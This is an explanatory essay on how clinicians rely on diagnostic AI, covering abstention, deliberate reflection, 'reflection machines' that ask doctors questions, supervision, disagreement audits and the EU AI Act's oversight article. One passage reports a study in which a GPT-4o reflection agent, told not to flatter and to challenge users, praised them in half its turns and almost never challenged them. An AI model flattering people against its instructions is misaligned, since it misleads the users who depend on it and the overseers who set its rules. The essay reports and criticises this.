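For patient C, the software could show no diagnosis and leave the case to the doctor. Engineers call this abstention. A simple rule would be to abstain whenever the list has more than two diagnoses. The doctor then has no wrong label to anchor on, and she knows the case is unusual or difficult.

In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to a clinician. Using stored mammograms from British screening, they estimated that it would produce 25% fewer false positives than two human readers, without missing more cancers, and would reduce clinicians' workload by 66%. But they calculated this from readings that radiologists had made without knowing which cases the system would defer, so the study couldn't show how that knowledge would affect them. A radiologist might read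 a deferred scan more carefully, or she might take the deferral as a sign of cancer and call back more healthy women.

The workload figure also depends on the AI deciding the remaining cases without human review. If a doctor still reviews every case, abstention saves her no time, and she may become less watchful when the software does give an answer.

Abstention also fails if staff can't see it, as when COMPOSER marks a patient "indeterminate" and no alert appears. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes warn users, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". Software that abstains needs to display a similar message, because staff can mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that the patient is fine.

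Somebody also has to set the threshold for abstaining, as with the flag in Hasan and colleagues' colonoscopy software. If a hospital wants fewer wrong labels, the software will also abstain on more cases it would have labelled correctly, and doctors will need time to assess the cases it leaves unlabelled.

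## Supporting reflective practice

When software does not assign a patient to a category, the doctor has to work out the case herself. Many professions prepare people for such cases by teaching reflective practice, the habit of examining one's own reasoning during and after work to correct and learn from it. The best-known account is Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983).

### Schön and the unclear case

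Schön argued against what he called technical rationality, the view that professionals solve well-defined problems by applying what researchers have discovered. He thought this view left out the hardest part of the job, which is deciding what the problem is. Standard methods work well on what he called the high ground, where the problem is clear. But many of the problems people care about most are in what he called the swamp, where cases are uncertain, unlike any in the textbook, or involve a conflict of values. Professionals can't look up which rule applies to these cases, so Schön thought their skill lay largely in how they handle them.

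Reflection-in-action happens while a practitioner can still change what she is doing. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics for pneumonia and expects the fever to fall within three days. When it doesn't, the surprise makes her doubt the diagnosis, and she orders a scan to look for a blood clot. Reflection-on-action comes afterwards, for example when she asks herself why she didn't think of a clot on the first day.

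If software labels the patient "pneumonia", it has already defined the problem for the doctor. That saves time when the case is straightforward, but in a messy case she may never ask whether it is the right problem.

Schön drew on detailed descriptions of practitioners at work, including an architect and a psychotherapist teaching their students, but he did not measure whether people who reflect make better decisions. The education researcher Michael Eraut later objected that nobody can reflect much in the middle of fast-moving work. That seems right about a resuscitation, but a radiologist grading a scan usually has at least a few minutes to reflect.

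### Deliberate reflection, step by step

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, turned the general idea into a fixed procedure called deliberate reflection. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* traces it to Schön and to the philosopher John Dewey. The doctor follows these steps, most of which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out:

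1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings you would expect if it were right but that are absent.
5. Name alternative diagnoses and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each.
6. Rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The fourth step is easy to skip, because a missing finding often leaves no trace in the notes.

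*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose case shows what the procedure could add. He is 40 and has had low back pain for over a year. Physiotherapy has not helped. He takes morphine, can't work and feels depressed. After he walks 500 metres, the pain gets worse and spreads to both legs, but the leg pain goes away when he rests. He tends to lean forward and finds walking downhill harder than uphill. His GP found no sign of nerve damage.

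A Dutch decision tool used his answers to a set of questionnaires to estimate a 28% chance that surgery would help him. The orthopaedic surgeon sent him to a pain-management programme instead. A surgeon who worked through the procedure first might have produced a table like this:

| Possible cause | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain with no identifiable cause | Very common, and he has had pain for over a year | Leg pain that starts after a certain distance and stops with rest | Very little, because this diagnosis predicts no particular pattern |
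| Spinal stenosis, a narrowing that squeezes the nerves in the spine | Pain in both legs on walking, relief with rest, leaning forward, more trouble downhill | He is young for it | Weakness or numbness, although many patients have neither when examined at rest |
| Narrowed arteries in the legs | Leg pain on walking, relief with rest | Walking uphill should be harder than walking downhill | Weak pulses in the feet, which nobody has recorded |

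His depression and morphine use fit severe pain from any cause, so they don't help to choose between the rows. The first row is the natural starting point, since Haselager and colleagues report that doctors can't find the cause in 85–90% of patients with chronic low back pain. But it still fits partly because so little could contradict it. Of the three, only stenosis explains the slope and the posture, so it should move to the top of the ranking, and a scan could confirm it.

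In the story, a physiotherapist on the pain programme eventually suspected stenosis. An MRI confirmed it, and three months after surgery the man had no symptoms. Haselager and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their proposal, and the table is much easier to fill in when the diagnosis is already known.

The table leaves out the 28% because it is an estimate the tool calculated from the questionnaires, not a finding. A surgeon who listed it alongside the man's symptoms could count the same evidence twice. The estimate could also be accurate for patients like him and still mislead her. Suppose 100 patients gave the same answers, and 20 of them had stenosis. If surgery would help 16 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80, the tool would be right to give all of them 28%. But if a scan showed that the man had stenosis, his chance of being helped would be 80%.

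### What trials of the procedure found

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) compared reflection with quick, intuitive diagnosis by having 42 internal medicine residents in north-east Brazil diagnose 16 cases. Reflection made no difference to accuracy in simple cases but improved it in complex ones, which fits Schön's view of where reflection matters.

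A 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues is closer to the problem of a misleading label. Residents first evaluated cases of certain diseases, then diagnosed new patients, some of whom looked similar but had a different disease. The earlier cases made the more experienced residents more likely to misdiagnose these patients. Reviewing the patients again using the reflective procedure corrected some of these errors.

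The form of reflection seems to matter. In their review *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, Mamede and Schmidt (2017) found particularly large benefits when instructions made physicians confront the evidence in the case. Studies of other kinds of reflection had conflicting results. A pop-up that reads "Are you sure?" may therefore do little good.

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that place deliberate reflection among the most effective ways to improve diagnostic reasoning. However, Mamede and Schmidt ran many of the trials themselves, and not everyone has found a benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who used a short or long version of the procedure were no more accurate than those who gave their first impression. One explanation in the paper is that students already reason slowly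 and analytically, so even their "first impressions" involved some reflection.

#### Errors that reflection can't fix

The students in that study also had low scores overall, which fits a more basic objection from Geoffrey Norman and other researchers. They have argued that many diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge, and that telling doctors to slow down or watch for biases does little to prevent these errors. A doctor who doesn't know that stenosis hurts more going downhill can write "worse downhill" on her list, but she won't know that it supports stenosis. If she has never heard of stenosis, she won't include a row for it.

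Reflection could plausibly have helped the surgeon in the story, because an orthopaedic surgeon knows about stenosis. But Haselager and colleagues expect the Dutch tool to shift non-surgical consultations to physician assistants, who know less about when surgery is appropriate. For them, a quick call to a surgeon might help more than a longer list of their own thoughts.

In its guide *Clinical decision making*, the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal cases, puts acquiring and retaining knowledge first among the ways to improve diagnosis. It suggests that experts use reflection and checklists to check a diagnosis after making it.

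Reflection may also help people learn. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2012) had one group of students reflect on practice cases, a second list possible diagnoses and a third give an immediate diagnosis. The reflection group improved between a test straight after practice and a later one, while the other two groups got worse. Comparing diseases finding by finding may help students remember what distinguishes them.

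None of these trials gave participants an AI output. *Improving diagnostic decision support through deliberate reflection* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2023) proposes designing diagnostic software around the procedure, on the grounds that existing systems bring only modest gains. Until someone tests such software, it is unclear whether a doctor who has just seen "28%" would fill in the table fairly or look for findings that agree with that figure.

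### Machines that ask questions

A reflection machine is a program that works alongside a decision-support system. Haselager and colleagues, who propose it, describe the decision-support system as thinking "for" the doctor and the reflection machine as thinking "against" her. Once she has a decision in mind, the reflection machine shows her a question about it but makes no recommendation. She can then keep or change her decision.

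The questions would come from three places: the weakest evidence for her decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and tests nobody has done that could have changed the recommendation. For the man with back pain, these might be:

- How much weight are you giving to his low mood, which could be a result of the pain?
- Why does his leg pain come on when he walks and stop when he rests?
- Would an MRI scan change your decision?

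The back-pain machine the researchers described did not yet exist, but their group had already built a simple prototype that dealt with four multiple-choice cases from medicine and law. If the program had low confidence in the user's answer, it asked whether she had considered a particular fact that she might have overlooked.

#### Ten kinds of question

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, tried to make the choice of questions more systematic. They combined a list of Socratic questions from education with a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems. The table gives their ten types, with clinical questions adapted from theirs:

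| Type | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Case information | How did the patient understand the questionnaire? |
| Relevance of the data | How likely is it that this symptom comes from this condition? |
| Dataset | Does the model leave out something that matters here, such as body weight? |
| Causal structure | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
| Alternatives | Have similar patients had a different treatment? |
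| The professional's assumptions | What are you taking for granted? |
| Preferences of those affected | Does the patient strongly prefer one treatment? |
| Consequences | Could this treatment have unintended effects? |
| Possible changes | Could something make the treatment more likely to work? |
| Model behaviour | Would you choose the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |

Several of these questions go beyond deliberate reflection, which concerns only the diagnosis. The last question can show that a recommendation depends on a threshold. If the recommendation would change at age 50 and the patient is 48, the doctor has reason to look at it again.

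An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher liked the taxonomy, but one of them noticed that it is hard to generate a question about something the data leave out, since many of the questions come from the data. If the questionnaires did not cover slopes, the machine could not generate a question about why the patient struggles downhill. A general question such as "Has anything been left out?" might help, but only if the doctor already has an idea of what to look for.

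A question can also push someone in the wrong direction. "Have you considered stenosis?" is close to a recommendation, and a doctor could over-rely on it as she might on a label. Haselager and colleagues recognise a related risk, that the machine's designers also influence the decision without anyone clearly taking responsibility for that influence.

#### How little testing there has been

Feedback on the taxonomy came from brief discussions with two medical and three educational researchers, and a larger group of education researchers also looked at it. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether the questions improve decisions. Apart from some preliminary work, including student theses, no published study seems to have tested a reflection machine with practising doctors.

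Fischer and colleagues cite two related experiments from 2023. Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that people were better at judging the logic of an explanation when it was phrased as a question. Federico Cabitza and colleagues showed physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The physicians valued the chance to reflect and became more confident in their final decisions, but their accuracy hardly changed. Raising confidence without improving accuracy could make over-reliance worse.

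Recent work on reflection and AI has mostly involved people other than practitioners. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) presents an agent that asks questions after people have written down their own thoughts about a decision, but the decisions aren't clinical. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of career planning. Over four days, some participants reflected in conversation with a GPT-4o agent, and others answered nearly the same questions on a static form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

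The researchers then checked 17,930 turns of conversation against the agent's instructions. The agent kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies. It was also instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. A hospital that tells a language model to question its doctors' decisions could have the same problem and not notice unless someone reads the transcripts. Fischer and colleagues advise against using language models to write the questions, because the questions could be irrelevant and a chatbot could increase over-reliance.

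Participants whom the agent pressed most often to decide were the most doubtful at the end. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but people who were already unsure probably also gave the agent more occasions to ask again. If the label is wrong, a doctor's doubt may help the patient.

A useful test would measure how many wrong decisions doctors correct and how many right ones they reverse when given the questions, compared with when they are given only the same extra time.

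### Making room for reflection at work

If the procedure takes five minutes and a doctor sees 30 patients a day, using it for every patient would take two and a half hours. The 2008 trial found no benefit in simple cases, so most of that time would be wasted. It makes more sense to reflect when something doesn't fit, when a score is close to the threshold, or when the doctor's first opinion differs from the label. These triggers miss cases where the doctor and the system confidently make the same mistake, so it is worth reflecting on a few randomly chosen cases too.

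de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that organisations often buy AI to get through more work. A tool that slows people down is hard to justify, particularly if a competitor sells a version that doesn't. Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, interviewed three experts on generative AI, who named time pressure as an obstacle to reflection and valued being able to discuss its use within a team. That is a very small sample, but it is hard to see how a clinician with no free minutes could benefit from better questions.

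#### Supervision and case review

Psychologists, counsellors and social workers already set aside time for reflective practice. In clinical supervision, a practitioner regularly discusses her cases with a colleague, who asks how she understands them and what she might have missed. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy expects its accredited members to have at least an hour and a half of supervision a month, however experienced they are.

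Supervision could help psychologists check AI-suggested labels if the supervisor hears about the client before hearing the label. Suppose software suggests that a woman has generalised anxiety disorder. If her psychologist first describes the woman's sleep, her worries and when they began, the supervisor may ask about a recent assault or an overactive thyroid. If the psychologist opens with the diagnosis, they may spend the hour discussing treatment.

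The supervisor still depends on what the psychologist tells her. If AI wrote the notes and left out a hesitation or an odd remark, that detail may never come up in supervision. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, worries about such notes and also fears that psychologists who lean on AI will become worse at supervising trainees. His article is a commentary that takes much of its evidence from other fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, so it is more useful for suggesting what to look for than as evidence of what has happened in psychology.

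Some experimental evidence supports holding people accountable for their decisions. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. This result may not apply to psychologists with a caseload, and supervision has purposes besides accountability. A practitioner who expects blame may hide her doubts instead of discussing them.

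Hospitals hold case reviews, such as meetings where radiologists discuss missed findings. These meetings usually start from a known error, so everyone knows where to look. To learn about reliance on AI, the group could first look at the scan as the radiologist saw it, with the software's marks and without knowing the outcome.

#### Recording reasons and auditing disagreement

A short written reason gives a supervisor or reviewer something to discuss, though "Agree with AI" is nearly useless for this. Asking which finding fits the label least well takes one line and uses the most demanding part of deliberate reflection. Professionals should answer this question for accepted outputs as well as rejected ones. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulation for psychologists working with AI, also treats deferring a decision as a separate response. A record with only "accept" and "reject"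 would leave out cases in which a professional sensibly waited for more information.

An audit of disagreement reviews cases where the professional and the system reached different answers. It can show that a doctor often rejects good advice, or that the system keeps failing with a certain kind of patient. But it leaves out cases where the doctor accepted the system's wrong answer.

Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A professional follows 80 of those errors and rejects the other 20, but she also rejects 20 correct outputs. An audit of her 40 disagreements would show that she was right half the time, but it would miss all 80 errors she accepted. If the reviewers also checked a random 100 of her 960 agreements, they could expect to find about eight of those errors. At least one reviewer should assess each case without seeing the system's output, or the reviewers may accept the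 same errors she did.

#### Practice without the system

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of automation could weaken their manual skills. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors' unaided detection suffers in the same way, but regular practice without AI would be a simple precaution.

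A radiologist could read ten old scans a month without AI and then see the correct answers. She would get clear feedback, which is often missing from everyday work, and no current patient would lose the benefit of the software. The department would also get an early sign if her unaided accuracy began to fall. Ten scans are too few to judge her by in one month, so the department would have to combine results over a year or more.

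### When reflection becomes a ritual

People stop noticing warnings they see too often. De Jong expects the same to happen with reflective prompts, as users learn to answer them without thinking. A doctor who has to name an alternative diagnosis for every patient may soon type "viral infection" each time. Her record would then show a careful process that never took place, and a reviewer might trust her decisions more because of it.

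Prompts to reflect would probably stay effective longer if they were less frequent and more specific. A hospital can check whether answering them has become routine by looking at how long people take to answer and how often they repeat the same words. If nobody ever changes a decision after a prompt, either the decisions were already very good or the prompt has no effect.

Prompts may also work best for those who need them least. De Jong cites the study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. In his own earlier research, participants engaged with the exercise when they felt able to solve the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI. An expert may find the exercise tedious or insulting. Software could adjust the prompts to each person, but it would have to assess their competence, and someone would have to decide whether they can refuse.

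His other worry is that the prompts could replace the skill they are meant to protect. A doctor who looks for alternatives only when prompted may stop doing so when the hospital changes its software. The students who practised with structured reflection in 2012 did better on a later test, which is mild evidence against this. But they were learning new material without AI, and most studies of reflection with AI last only one session.

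Settling the matter would take a longer trial. Researchers could randomise professionals to use AI with or without reflective prompts for several months, then take away both the AI and the prompts and give everyone new cases. If the group that had prompts did worse, its members would have come to depend on them.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These systems include many that affect medical care, court decisions and access to public benefits. The people responsible for oversight must be able to stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

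The duties aren't yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers systems the Act lists by use, such as tools that help judges or assess benefit claims. The later date covers AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

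Fischer and colleagues present their questions as one way to support the oversight that the Act requires. But Article 14 doesn't mention reflection, and a provider might try to satisfy the clause on over-reliance with a paragraph in the manual and a short training course. That would be weak protection, because planted errors misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how often staff follow wrong outputs.

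Too much emphasis on the individual overseer could also be unfair to her. Fischer and colleagues argue that developers and regulators must test a system before doctors use it. They cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and wants institutions to take over more of the responsibility for oversight. A caseworker can question one odd profile, but she can't tell from her own cases that the system misclassifies a tenth of all claimants, and even if she found out, she may not have the authority to stop using it.
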